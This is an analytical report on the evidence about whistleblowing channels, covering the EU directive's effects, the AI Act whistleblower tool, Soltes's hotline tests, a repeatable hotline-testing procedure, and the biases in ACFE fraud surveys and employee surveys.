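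Both studies deal mostly with laws, courts and public authorities. The third, by a project called VoiceGuard, asked whistleblowers what happened when they reported. Many said they got no response from internal channels, though in Luxembourg 80% said their report was handled professionally. VoiceGuard interviewed only 16 people in six countries, so one or two people could change a country's percentage a lot. People with bad experiences may also be easier to find through lawyers and support groups. The interviews show that channels can fail badly under the directive, but not how often they do.

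The Commission's full evaluation was due by 17 December 2025 and is late. In April 2026 Nowers expected it by the end of the year. Because the EU is trying to cut paperwork for businesses, she and Terracol expect companies to ask for the threshold for having a channel to be raised from 50 workers to 250. That would exempt all the mid-sized companies that were given two extra years to comply. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* recommends that governments enforce the directive without changing its text. The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* also found large gaps in practice, but many of the people consulted for it wanted the directive's scope widened, particularly to workplace and social issues.

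### Did the mandate increase reporting?

The directive requires a very large number of employers to open internal hotlines, but there is no official EU-wide count of the reports they receive. Governments must submit yearly statistics on external reports if they have them centrally, and the directive has no similar requirement for internal reports.

Denmark has some of the best public figures because its public bodies must publish an annual report on their whistleblowing channels. Transparency International Denmark's *Whistleblowing 2025* (2026) collected these reports. Among bodies with at least one case, the number of cases per 100 employees rose every year, from 0.109 in 2022 to 0.194 in 2025, or about one case for every 500 employees.

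Danish bodies rejected about two thirds of the cases in 2025. The most common recorded reason was that the law didn't cover the matter, and the second was that it didn't cover the reporter. This may mean that staff misunderstand the channel, or that they have nowhere better to take an ordinary workplace complaint. The number of cases the bodies processed more than doubled, from 237 in 2022 to 568 in 2025. Part of that increase came from counting more annual reports (202, up from 177), and the totals include external reports made to a national office. The series also starts in the new law's first year, so it shows a new channel becoming better known, without establishing whether people reported less before the law.

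External reports have risen too. Denmark's national office received 282 in 2025, a 51% increase, according to GRIP's *Denmark’s National Whistleblower Scheme sees record number of reports during 2025*. In France, the Defender of Rights, a public ombudsman, received more than 900 whistleblower complaints in 2025, up from 519 the year before, according to Modern Ghana's *Whistleblowing is on the rise in France*. The ombudsman attributes this partly to greater awareness of the law. These figures are weak evidence about internal hotlines, since people may go to an authority because they have just heard of it or because their employer ignored them.

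The main source on company hotlines is NAVEX, the vendor that supplied Stubben and Welch with their data. Its median for organisations based in Europe rose 45%, from 0.53 reports per 100 employees in 2022 to 0.77 in 2025. Although 2022 was after the original deadline, most national laws weren't complete until 2023, so the 2022 figure is a rough baseline for much of the EU.

North America is a useful comparison because the directive doesn't apply there. The median for organisations based in North America rose from 1.65 to 1.86 reports per 100 employees over the same years, or 13%. Europe's median rose much faster in percentage terms, but the absolute increases were almost equal, at 0.24 reports per 100 employees in Europe and 0.21 in North America. Whether Europe's increase was unusual therefore depends on whether one compares percentages or absolute changes, and the data don't show which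 comparison is right.

A more serious problem with using these figures to judge the mandate is that NAVEX includes only organisations that received at least ten reports in the year. At the European median rate, a company needs about 1,300 workers to reach ten reports. A company with 249 workers would need four reports per 100 employees, more than five times the median. The data therefore almost entirely exclude companies with 50 to 249 workers, many of which had no hotline until the law required one. The data mostly describe large organisations, many of which probably had hotlines already.

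The set of customers also changes from year to year. If organisations with active hotlines joined after 2022, the median could rise without any existing customer receiving more reports. Companies are classified by where they are headquartered, so a complaint from a German company's factory in Texas counts as European. The region presumably also includes British and Swiss companies, whose domestic operations the directive doesn't cover.

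Changes in record-keeping could also produce a rise. In 2025 the European median was 0.50 for organisations that tracked only phone and web reports, and 0.95 for those that also logged reports from other sources, such as conversations with managers. The directive requires employers to record every report they receive under it. A company that began writing down complaints it used to handle in conversation would show more reports even if its staff spoke up no more than before.

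The base figure can also depend on the edition, because NAVEX added a decimal place to its medians in 2023. A median published as 0.5 could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, so the rise to 0.77 could be anything from 40% to 71%.

A better test would use the uneven timing of the national laws. Researchers could follow the same companies through the whole period and check whether reports rose in Sweden when its law took effect, before they rose in Poland. They would need data on companies of all sizes, including how many already had a hotline. Without that, it is unclear from the European figures whether the directive changed how often people speak up.

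### Breaches of the AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In November 2025, the Commission opened a whistleblowing channel to the office (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or to a company whose AI systems the office supervises. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning the person's name.

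The whistleblower should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Members of the public can use a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but they must give their names.

When the Commission opened its AI Act whistleblowing channel, the directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the Act. That was due to change on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until then, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the breach also fell into an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. The Commission set out this timetable before the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, so anyone planning to rely on the protection should have a lawyer check it against the amended text.

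Once the protection applies, it covers reports to the employer and to the AI Office, because the directive treats reports to EU bodies like any other external report. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe is protected only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns a breach of the AI Act or another law within the directive's scope. A broken company promise would not be enough by itself, except in countries, such as France, that also protect reports of harm to the public interest.

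The 50-worker threshold applies to each legal entity, so an American AI company whose European subsidiary employs 30 people would not normally have to open an internal channel there. Its European staff could use the AI Office's inbox and any hotline the parent company chose to give them.

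## Checking whether a hotline answers

The most direct way to test whether a hotline exists only on paper is to contact it. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of large American companies in summer and autumn 2017. He circulated the results in a working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), and published a revised version in the Journal of Accounting Research as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020). About a fifth of the companies had a fault in at least one reporting channel, and about a tenth did not reply in time.

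### Four questions for 250 companies

Soltes randomly selected 250 of the 685 American companies, excluding real estate investment trusts, in two stock indexes of large and mid-sized firms. Their average market value was $32 billion, compared with under $7 billion for listed companies in general. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applied to all of them, so each should have had an anonymous channel for accounting concerns.

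He wrote four messages, each asking the company for advice:

- **Bribery.** A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for an event at his child's school. The council makes zoning decisions that affect the company. A colleague suggests getting the request from someone else at the school. Is it all right to go ahead?
- **Financial manipulation.** Last quarter's unpaid invoices are using up this quarter's budget, so a supervisor suggests delaying a similar amount of this quarter's payments. Should the employee do it?
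- **Harassment.** A photo on Facebook shows a colleague at a white-supremacist rally with a swastika sign. Does that violate company policy?
- **Discrimination.** A supervisor gives accounts to the people who get on best with the client, which in practice means those who drink with the client. The writer doesn't drink, for religious reasons. What should he or she do?

Compliance officers from outside the sample thought the first drafts were too precise and tidy to pass for real reports, so Soltes made them more casual.

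Soltes asked questions instead of making accusations partly because companies investigate accusations in private and often won't tell the reporter what they did. Someone who asks a question can see whether the company answers it. The university's lawyers also worried about liability for fraudulent misrepresentation if a company spent money investigating a false report, and a vague question about a decision still to be made gives a company less to investigate. He also agreed not to name the companies.

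He had planned to ask by phone as well, but in a pilot the message that reached the company depended heavily on the operator who typed it up, and correcting the text could have taken more than half an hour per call. One company's line cut him off twice, both times while the operator was fetching a PIN for follow-up. He therefore sent the questions only through web forms, or by email where a company had no form. On the phone lines he checked that someone would take an anonymous report, then said he would call back. The study therefore provides little evidence of how accurately operators record reports, although a phone number was the most common channel in the survey by ACFE and The IIA.

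Soltes checked for replies about two weeks after sending each question and did not count automatic acknowledgements. He recorded a failure if the company closed the case without replying or had not replied after 14 days. Someone deciding about a parking lot can't wait much longer. One company took three weeks to answer the parking lot question, apologised for a problem with its mailbox, and said that the request was definitely a conflict of interest.

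### Dead links and wrong numbers

Soltes found 53 obstacles at 49 companies, or 20% of the sample. He could not test another 19 companies, in some cases because the contact details were behind a company login. Web forms accounted for 43 of the obstacles. The most common, in 20 cases, was a link that led only to a vendor's general website. The vendor's staff told callers to ask their employer for the right address. Another 13 forms were incomplete, for example because they required a location but did not list the company's own locations. Emails to four addresses bounced, and two phone lines were disconnected.

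Two companies' channels undermined the anonymity they advertised. One had an inbox for anonymous reports that accepted messages only from company email addresses. At the other, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report.

A company counted among the fifth with faults if any one of its channels had a fault, even if the others worked, so these companies were not necessarily unreachable. Soltes's counts of obstacles that effectively prevent a report through the affected channel add up to 16, so at most 16 of the 231 companies he could test, or 7%, had such an obstacle. Phone lines did well, with five obstacles among 214. Still, an employee who has spent weeks working up the courage to report may not try a second channel after the first one fails.

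Most of these obstacles look like neglect. Soltes suggests that companies set up a working hotline and then fail to maintain it. Outside vendors ran more than 90% of the phone lines and all but one of the web forms, and some clients had apparently not noticed that the vendor's page was faulty. Obstacles were more common at companies with a *lower* predicted risk of weak financial controls. Soltes guesses that fewer people use the hotlines at those companies, so nobody discovers the faults. But the characteristics he measured explained little of the difference between companies.

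### What the companies replied

Of the 638 questions counted in the working paper, 64 got no reply within two weeks. In 2018 Soltes concluded that critics overstate how often companies disregard allegations. The same result is framed more critically in the 2020 abstract, which states that approximately 10% of firms do not respond in a timely manner.

The 10% in the working paper is a share of questions. The share of companies that failed at least once could be much higher. The harassment question alone went unanswered at 19 companies, and if the 64 failures all came from different companies, more than a third of those contacted would have failed once. Each question went to only 152 to 164 companies, because many had no web form or email address that Soltes could use.

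The average response time was 4.7 days across 628 questions. Only 574 questions got a timely reply, so the average must include some late replies or closed cases. The financial and workplace questions went unanswered at similar rates, between 7.5% and 11.6%. These companies evidently ran their hotlines for more than the accounting complaints that section 301 covers.

Most replies asked for more details. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the parking lot without asking for more details, about half said yes and half said no. One called the loan a way to be a good steward to the community, while another said its anti-bribery and lobbying policies prohibited it. On the invoices, some companies saw possible fraud and others saw ordinary cash management. Which it was depends on whether the company would still record the expenses in the right quarter, a detail the message left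 out. Two companies referred the writer to local human resources staff, who may not recognise an accounting problem.

Of the replies signed by a named person, 18% treated the invoice question as serious, compared with 4% of unsigned replies. Soltes suspects that differences in staff and procedures matter more than the company characteristics he measured. An employee's chance of getting good advice may depend a lot on who opens the message.

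### Companies that discourage anonymity

Thirty-three companies, or 13%, had a code of conduct that discouraged anonymous reports, for example by encouraging people to identify themselves. These companies had a higher predicted risk of weak financial controls. Soltes calculated this risk from features such as size, age, losses and restructuring, so a higher risk doesn't mean that anyone had found a weakness. Companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were also more likely to discourage anonymity. The estimated probability was 10% for a company with one violation and 17% for a company with three, although having any violations, compared with having none, made no clear difference.

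One possible explanation is that companies with something to hide don't want it reported. Soltes also considers a more innocent one, that companies with more problems want to know who is reporting so they can resolve cases faster. Anonymous reports are harder to investigate, and a company that says so in its code may just be honest. His data can't separate these explanations or show whether the wording kept anyone from reporting.

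### Answering is different from investigating

Soltes never answered the companies' requests for more details, so he could not see what they would have done next. He does quote an example from the security company ADT of what can go wrong after a report arrives. ADT's forensic audit manager wrote in Fraud Magazine that the company's ethics hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, but that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the actionable ones. Investigators also did not talk to other departments.

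During one investigation, the auditors found that more than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same scheme to steal company assets. By then the scheme had cost over $100,000. The manager estimated that the loss might have been only $7,000 if ADT had properly investigated the first call. This is one insider's estimate, and he had an interest in showing the value of investigations. But ADT had received and recorded the calls, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether someone took the report.

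The four questions were also easy, because the most powerful person in any of them was a supervisor or a local politician. A compliance officer who answers a stranger's question about a parking lot within five days may respond very differently to a report that names the chief financial officer.

Soltes also excluded small companies, because several odd messages in two months would stand out and because fewer of them have web forms. He expected the exclusion to make hotlines look better than they are, since large companies are more likely to have a dedicated compliance department. Even within his sample, companies with lower revenue had somewhat more obstacles.

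### Official interest in testing

Soltes proposed that the FBI call a company's hotline before prosecutors bring charges, because a company already in trouble may fix its hotline before giving prosecutors evidence about it. An early call would help show whether the company deserved credit at sentencing.

Official guidance has since moved towards testing hotlines, but leaves companies to do it. According to JD Supra, the U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 revision of its guidance for prosecutors added questions about whether a hotline is effective. In the current edition, the department suggests tracking one report from start to finish, but doesn't specify how often. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Soltes's study, so the best figures on whether hotlines answer are for large American companies in 2017.

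### A test that an organisation can repeat

An organisation that tests its own hotline can go further than Soltes did, because it can authorise the test and check its own files. Someone outside the team that runs the hotline, such as a member of the audit committee, should be in charge of the test. The procedure below combines his method with the department's suggestion, and its frequencies are only a starting point.

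| Check | What to record | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every month, try each channel and stop before submitting a report | Date, channel, source of the contact details, any fault | The channel can't take a report, or an "anonymous" one demands a name or company login |
| Every quarter, send a question through each channel | Text sent and text received, who received it, date and content of the first human reply | No human reply in 14 days, a changed meaning, or approval of risky conduct without asking for the facts |
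| Every year, trace a random sample of real reports, plus all those about senior people | Date of each step, who made each decision, reason for closing, earlier reports on the same matter | No reason for closing, a handler who answers to the accused, or repeated reports that nobody connected |

For the monthly check, the tester should use the contact details that employees see on posters, on the intranet and in the code of conduct. The tester should also try from a personal phone and outside office hours, in every language the company offers.

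The quarterly question should be realistic and concern a decision that nobody has made yet. For example, the tester could ask, "Suppose an executive asked me to backdate a contract. Who would see my report?" This question accuses nobody, and the reply shows whether the executive's subordinates would handle the case. The tester should prepare answers to likely follow-up questions so that the exchange can continue past the point where Soltes had to stop. In phone tests, the tester can compare the operator's record with the script to measure the distortion that led Soltes to drop phone reports.

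Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a hotline is reliable. A hotline that loses one report in ten at random would still pass four tests in a row 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A tester would need 29 tests for a 95% chance of catching at least one loss. But a single failure is enough reason to look for the cause.

The yearly check doesn't require made-up reports, and it is the one that could have revealed ADT's problem. The reviewer should have no role in the cases and should see reporters' names only when necessary.

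Test questions can still do harm. Soltes designed his messages to prevent costly investigations, but one company replied to the invoice question that it had hired an outside forensics expert. A test should therefore never describe a real or identifiable colleague, or invent an emergency such as a threat of violence. The person in charge should step in before anyone spends much money or questions an employee.

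Soltes also had to avoid claiming to be an employee. A company can solve this by having a volunteer on its staff send the question. It should tell the people who handle reports that it will run tests during the year, without giving dates, and that they must treat every message as real. After each test, the person in charge should tell them which message was the test and remove it from the hotline's statistics.

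## Reading fraud surveys that credit tips with most detections

To learn whether hotlines reveal real wrongdoing, researchers can look at frauds that organisations have already discovered and ask what led to each discovery. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has published 14 such studies since 1996. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 43% of frauds were first detected through a tip and 15% through internal audit, the next most common source.

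A tip is any information from a person that first reveals a fraud, whether or not it came through a hotline. Tips therefore account for the largest share of detections, though less than half. This share is much weaker evidence for hotlines than it looks, because of which frauds the survey included and how the tips arrived.

### How ACFE collected its cases

From July to September 2025, ACFE ran an online survey open to Certified Fraud Examiners, who hold its professional qualification. It asked each examiner to describe the largest occupational fraud, meaning fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for, that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure they had identified the culprit. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

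In 90% of the cases, somebody stole or misused the employer's assets. Corruption, such as taking kickbacks from a supplier, occurred in 45%, and false financial statements in 6%. Some cases involved more than one type. The median loss was $104,000. The survey mostly covers people stealing from their employers, so it offers little evidence on whether staff report a dangerous product or a lie to a regulator.

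Management review detected 13% of the frauds, and no other method detected more than 5%. External auditors detected 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Another 14% were anonymous, and some of those presumably came from employees. According to ACFE, about a third of tips came from outsiders.

ACFE also reports that frauds at organisations with a formal reporting mechanism had a median loss of $100,000 and lasted a median of 11 months before detection, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at organisations without one. A separate table in the same report gives 12 months for organisations with a hotline, which makes little difference to the comparison.

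### A table that does not fit the headline

The report's table of losses by detection method includes only 341 tip cases out of a total of 1,044, so tips make up 33% of the cases in that table instead of 43%.

ACFE leaves out blank and "don't know" answers, which could explain why the table covers fewer than 2,402 cases but can't easily explain the lower share for tips. If all 2,402 respondents had answered, a 43% share would mean about 1,030 tip cases, and the 5% share for document examination would mean about 120 cases. The table has 341 and 81. It is missing about two thirds of the expected tip cases but only a third of the expected document examination cases, whereas a random subset would have lost both at about the same rate. The table also gives a median loss of $138,000 for tips, which isn't in the report's chart of losses by detection method.

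The report gives no explanation. ACFE may have used a narrower set of cases without saying so, or it may have made a mistake. Some entries in the report's other statistical tables are impossible. For example, the loss for banks is listed as $115,000 at the 25th percentile and $100,000 at the median, but a 25th percentile cannot exceed the median.

43% is probably the better figure for the whole survey, because the regional shares also average about 43% and ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) found the same share. Even in the odd table, tips revealed twice as many frauds as internal audit did. But ACFE's figures for the cost of frauds revealed by tips are not reliable.

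### Which frauds get into the survey

Each examiner described only his or her largest case, so ACFE's "typical" fraud is larger than the typical fraud examiners investigate. About 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years, and for them the survey leaves out the smaller cases, which were at least 19 of every 20 they handled. Tips might reveal large frauds more often than small ones, since more people are likely to notice a large one, but the reverse is also possible, and the survey can't show which is true.

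The survey includes only frauds where the investigation is complete and the culprit has been identified, which probably favours tips. Someone who reports a fraud often names the person responsible, while an auditor who finds money missing from the accounts may never learn who took it. In an invented example, tips and audits each uncover 100 frauds, and investigators identify the culprit in 80 of the tip cases and 50 of the audit cases. Tips would then account for 80 of the 130 frauds in the survey, or 62%, even though tips and audits had found equally many.

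The same rule also excludes cases in which a hotline failed. If an employee reports a fraud and the company never investigates, there is no completed case for anyone to describe. If an auditor finds the same fraud two years later, the examiner may credit internal audit and never learn of the earlier report. ADT's auditors found the earlier calls about a theft scheme only because they went back and looked for them.

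Because of their jobs, ACFE's members also see a disproportionate number of the frauds that tips and audits reveal. Of the survey's respondents, 39% were fraud examiners or investigators, 22% were internal auditors and only 2% were external auditors. A fraud investigator's work often begins when somebody passes on a tip. A shop manager who notices missing cash, dismisses the cashier and tells nobody else has also detected a fraud, but that fraud will never reach a fraud examiner or the survey.

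The headline figure also depends on where the members work. Tips revealed 36% of the frauds in the United States and Canada and 54% of those in Latin America and the Caribbean. If ACFE had surveyed only members in the United States and Canada, it would have reported a figure seven points lower.

### How many tips come through a hotline

People can also pass on tips without a hotline, by talking to a supervisor or an executive. In the 2024 edition, ACFE reported that only 53% of tips came through a formal reporting mechanism such as a hotline. Since tips revealed 43% of the frauds in that edition, tips through a formal mechanism revealed about 23% (0.43 × 0.53).

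Some of the reports made through formal mechanisms came from customers and vendors. Employees supplied 52% of all tips in 2024. If they used formal mechanisms as often as outsiders did, their reports through those mechanisms revealed about 12% of the detected frauds (0.23 × 0.52). This estimate is rough because employees can easily speak to a manager and may use the hotline less than outsiders do. Still, it is much closer than 43% to what an internal staff hotline contributes.

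At 12%, staff reports through a hotline would still detect about as many frauds as internal audit, which found 14% that year, and a hotline is usually much cheaper than an audit department. But a board that reads the 43% as the hotline's share would overestimate that share more than threefold.

### Why losses are lower at organisations with hotlines

The difference in median loss, $100,000 with a hotline and $150,000 without one, is the survey's most direct evidence that hotlines save money. But ACFE says only that controls such as hotlines are associated with lower losses, and there are several reasons in its tables to doubt that hotlines caused the difference.

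All 18 anti-fraud controls in the survey were associated with lower median losses. The median loss was $100,000 at organisations with a code of conduct and $200,000 at those without one, a larger difference than for hotlines. External audits of financial statements were associated with exactly the same difference as hotlines, although external auditors first detected only 2% of the frauds. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve fraud losses. More likely, well-run organisations tend to have all of these controls, so the difference measured for each one includes the effects of the others.

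Size accounts for part of this. Of the victim organisations with 100 or more employees, 85% had a hotline, compared with 24% of the smaller ones. The smaller organisations made up about 22% of all cases, so they account for nearly 60% of the cases without a hotline and about 7% of those with one. The comparison is therefore largely between small organisations and larger ones. Small organisations were also far less likely to have an internal audit department (38% against 92%) or to train employees about fraud (25% against 77%). Size can't be the whole explanation, because the median loss was $126,000 at small organisations and nearly as high at the very largest.

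The comparison also includes only discovered frauds, so the median loss can differ even if the hotline prevents no losses. Suppose two companies each suffer the same five frauds, costing $20,000, $50,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $400,000. The company without a hotline discovers the second, fourth and fifth, so its median loss is $150,000. The other company discovers all five through its hotline, so its median is $100,000. Exposing two more frauds is useful, but both companies lost the same amount.

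The size of the gap is also unstable. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), the median losses were $100,000 with a hotline and $200,000 without. By the 2026 edition, the gap had halved to $50,000, but hotlines are unlikely to have become half as useful in four years. Examiners also seem to report losses in round numbers. In the 2026 edition, half of the 18 controls have a median loss of exactly $100,000 among organisations that had the control. When many answers are the same few round figures, a small change in the mix of cases can move a median by tens of thousands of dollars.

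Another ACFE claim shows how easily such percentages mislead. The 2026 report states that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that revealed a fraud. This appears to rest on the finding that 71% of the employees who submitted such tips had been trained and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations surveyed trained their employees, so about 67% of these tipsters should have been trained even if training made no difference. On these figures, trained employees were about 1.2 times as likely as untrained ones to submit such a tip.

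### How a collapsed auditor helped to measure hidden fraud

Every percentage so far is a share of detected frauds. Converting it to a share of all frauds requires knowing how many go undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, all of these companies came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices also examined them more closely. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients could not have improved their conduct in anticipation.

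The method needs two assumptions. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients must have been as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and after it, the extra scrutiny must have exposed all of their earlier frauds. Suppose there were 1,000 Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies, with 90 frauds in each group. Scrutiny exposes all 90 among Andersen's former clients, while normal methods expose 30 among the others. An outsider sees only the 90 and the 30, but can divide one by the other to learn that normal methods catch a third. In general:

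P(caught | fraud, other auditor) = P(fraud and caught | other auditor) ÷ P(fraud and caught | Andersen)

The actual comparison covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They used four measures of fraud, and the estimated chance of detection depends on the measure:

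| Measure | Cases | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to reveal | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to catch those kinds of fraud.

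The estimate changes if either assumption is wrong. Scrutiny surely missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients. If it exposed only 80% of them, the true detection rate elsewhere would be 0.8 × 33%, or about 27%, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their figure an upper bound. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud 50% more often than other companies, the true rate would be 1.5 × 33%, or about 50%. The researchers checked for this with eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounts from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. They also repeated the comparison for frauds discovered between 2004 and 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference.

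The way the researchers define fraud is a harder weakness to fix. Companies settle these lawsuits out of court, so nobody proves intent, and most of the cases behind the best estimate are corrections to accounts, which the researchers say do not capture fraud as such. The estimate has also changed since an earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), which put the share detected at one quarter. This evidence can't place the share much more precisely than between a quarter and a half.

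### The arithmetic of undetected fraud

If organisations detect one fraud in three, dividing a share of detected frauds by three gives the share of all frauds.

| How the fraud comes to light | Share of detected frauds | Share of all frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Any tip | 43% | 14% |
| – of these, through a formal mechanism | 23% | 8% |
| – of these, from an employee (rough estimate) | 12% | 4% |
| Any other method | 57% | 19% |
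| Nobody finds it | – | 67% |

Across the confidence interval for the detection rate, the share for tips ranges from 10% to 19%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation combines two different populations. Dyck and colleagues studied misleading statements to investors by large American companies around 2000, while ACFE's cases are mostly thefts from employers of every size around the world in the 2020s. Nobody knows whether a third is the right detection rate for stolen inventory or padded expenses.

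The 14% is also an average over organisations with and without hotlines, so it isn't the success rate of a hotline. But it shows how much the claim that tips reveal 43% of frauds can overstate tips' share once undetected frauds are counted. The ranking of detection methods stays the same because every share shrinks by the same proportion, but undetected frauds may differ in kind from detected ones. For example, if a bookkeeper works alone and falsifies records in private, there is no witness to submit a tip, however well the hotline is publicised.

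### Who reveals fraud at large listed companies

An earlier study by the same researchers gives tips less prominence than ACFE does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; final version 2010) examined the reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection took "a village", including employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than depending on the obvious watchdogs of investors, the SEC and auditors. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or stood to gain money by doing so. Concern for reputation seemed to motivate few of them, apart from journalists covering large cases.

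Employees are one important group among several. The results probably differ from ACFE's mainly because the cases come from a different source. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits and left out companies with assets of $750 million or less, dismissed suits and settlements below $3 million. The remaining cases are frauds on investors that became public and expensive, and senior managers are often behind these. A warehouse worker can notice a colleague stealing stock, but few employees see how a finance department arrives at its quarterly revenue.

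Some of the cases had little to do with accounting. The auction house Sotheby's is in the sample because the Justice Department charged it with fixing prices, and its shareholders then sued, complaining that it had not told them how much of its revenue depended on the scheme. An official investigation exposed the scheme. In cases like this, a journalist or regulator can easily be credited with uncovering a fraud that insiders had known about for years.

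Lawsuits, like sentencing records, leave out the successes of internal hotlines, because a fraud that the board stops early may never reach court. If the board confirms a larger fraud and announces it, the public record may credit the company without mentioning the employee who reported it. A sample of lawsuits therefore probably understates internal reporting, while ACFE's survey of investigators probably overstates it.

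### What the surveys do support

Both sources show that employees matter and that external auditors reveal fewer frauds than one might expect. Because the sources have opposite biases, this agreement is more convincing than either would be alone. In ACFE's data, tips have been the most common method of detection in every edition since 1996. For internal audit to have actually detected the most frauds in 2026, the survey would have to exaggerate the ratio of tips to internal audit findings almost threefold. That is possible, but none of the selection effects above seems large enough to cause it.

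It's therefore reasonable to conclude that organisations learn of many known frauds because a person told them, and that audits and automated checks can't replace those people. It's less certain that a formal channel brings in information that would not have arrived otherwise. The best evidence in the surveys comes from the 2024 edition, which found that organisations with hotlines were nearly twice as likely to detect a fraud through a tip as those without. This is more direct evidence of whether hotlines bring in tips than the comparison of losses is. But it too may partly reflect size, because the owner of a ten-person firm can spot a theft in person. A comparison of organisations of similar size would be more convincing.

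In the surveys, about a third of tips come from outsiders, so a company that posts its reporting form only on the staff intranet gives up a large source of information about theft and kickbacks. Of the tips made through formal mechanisms in 2026, 46% came by web form, 34% by email and 23% by phone, so a phone line alone is a poor choice. For every fraud it confirms, a company can also record who first raised the matter, how and when, which gives it better evidence about its own hotline than ACFE can offer.

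## What employees see, whether they report it and to whom

Employee surveys are the main evidence on how many witnesses report wrongdoing and to whom, because they include people who saw it and never told anyone. Some also cover how managers and colleagues treated those who reported. Fraud surveys, by contrast, start from frauds that have already been discovered.

Depending on the published survey, between 5% and 65% of employees saw misconduct in the past year, and between 40% and 72% of witnesses reported it. Much of this variation comes from how each survey chose its respondents and worded its questions.

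### Four surveys side by side

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American association of compliance professionals and academics, has surveyed employees since 1994. Its 2023 report, *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace*, covers 42 countries and gives the median country's result. The polling firm Ipsos collected the answers from online panels between August 2022 and January 2023. ECI's 2024 report, which has the same title, uses the same round of data but covers only Americans at for-profit companies.

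The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* describes an international survey that the Institute of Business Ethics, a British organisation, ran with the Compliance Institute in 2024. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* gives figures from the polling company Gallup, but no sample size. Ethisphere, which sells assessments of ethical culture to companies, based its *2024 Ethical Culture Report* on surveys of staff at hundreds of organisations.

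| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Saw misconduct | Witnesses who reported it | Reporters who perceived retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, worldwide | 75,495 employees in 42 countries | Any of 26 listed types in the past year | 65% | 72% | 46% |
| ECI, United States | 2,845 employees of for-profit companies | Any of a list of types | 46% | 64% | 49% |
| Institute of Business Ethics | Over 12,000 employees in 16 countries | Awareness of misconduct or illegal activity in the past year | 25% | – | – |
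| Gallup | Employees | Knowledge of unethical behaviour | – | 40% | – |
| Ethisphere | Nearly two million responses from 121 countries, 2020 to 2024 | Unethical behaviour or misconduct at the company in the past year | 5% | 50% | – |

### Why the rates differ

The wording of the question greatly affects the results, as ECI's own data show. In 2020, ECI surveyed 14,000 employees in ten countries. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) calculated the worldwide results from one general question about misconduct. ECI later switched to a list of specific types of misconduct, and its *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) gives the 2020 results using that list.

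| Median of ten countries, 2020 | One general question | List of specific types |
|---|---|---|
| Saw misconduct | 33% | 60% |
| Witnesses who reported it | 81% | 68% |
| Reporters who perceived retaliation | 61% | 46% |

The list nearly doubled the share of witnesses and lowered the other two rates. People asked a general question probably recall events they already think of as misconduct. With a list, they also recall things like a boss favouring a friend, which fewer people bother to report and which are less likely to lead to retaliation when reported. The results from the two methods are closer for the share of *all* employees who suffered for reporting. Multiplying the three rates gives about 16% with the general question and 19% with the list, although multiplying medians is only approximate.

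The reporting rate also depends on how a survey treats people who saw several instances of misconduct. ECI counts them as reporters if they reported at least one. By that measure, 86% of witnesses in the United States reported in 2020, but ECI found much lower rates for the most common individual types of misconduct, from 40% for favouritism to 60% for abusive behaviour. A company that takes "72% of witnesses report" to mean that it hears about 72% of misconduct would be far too optimistic.

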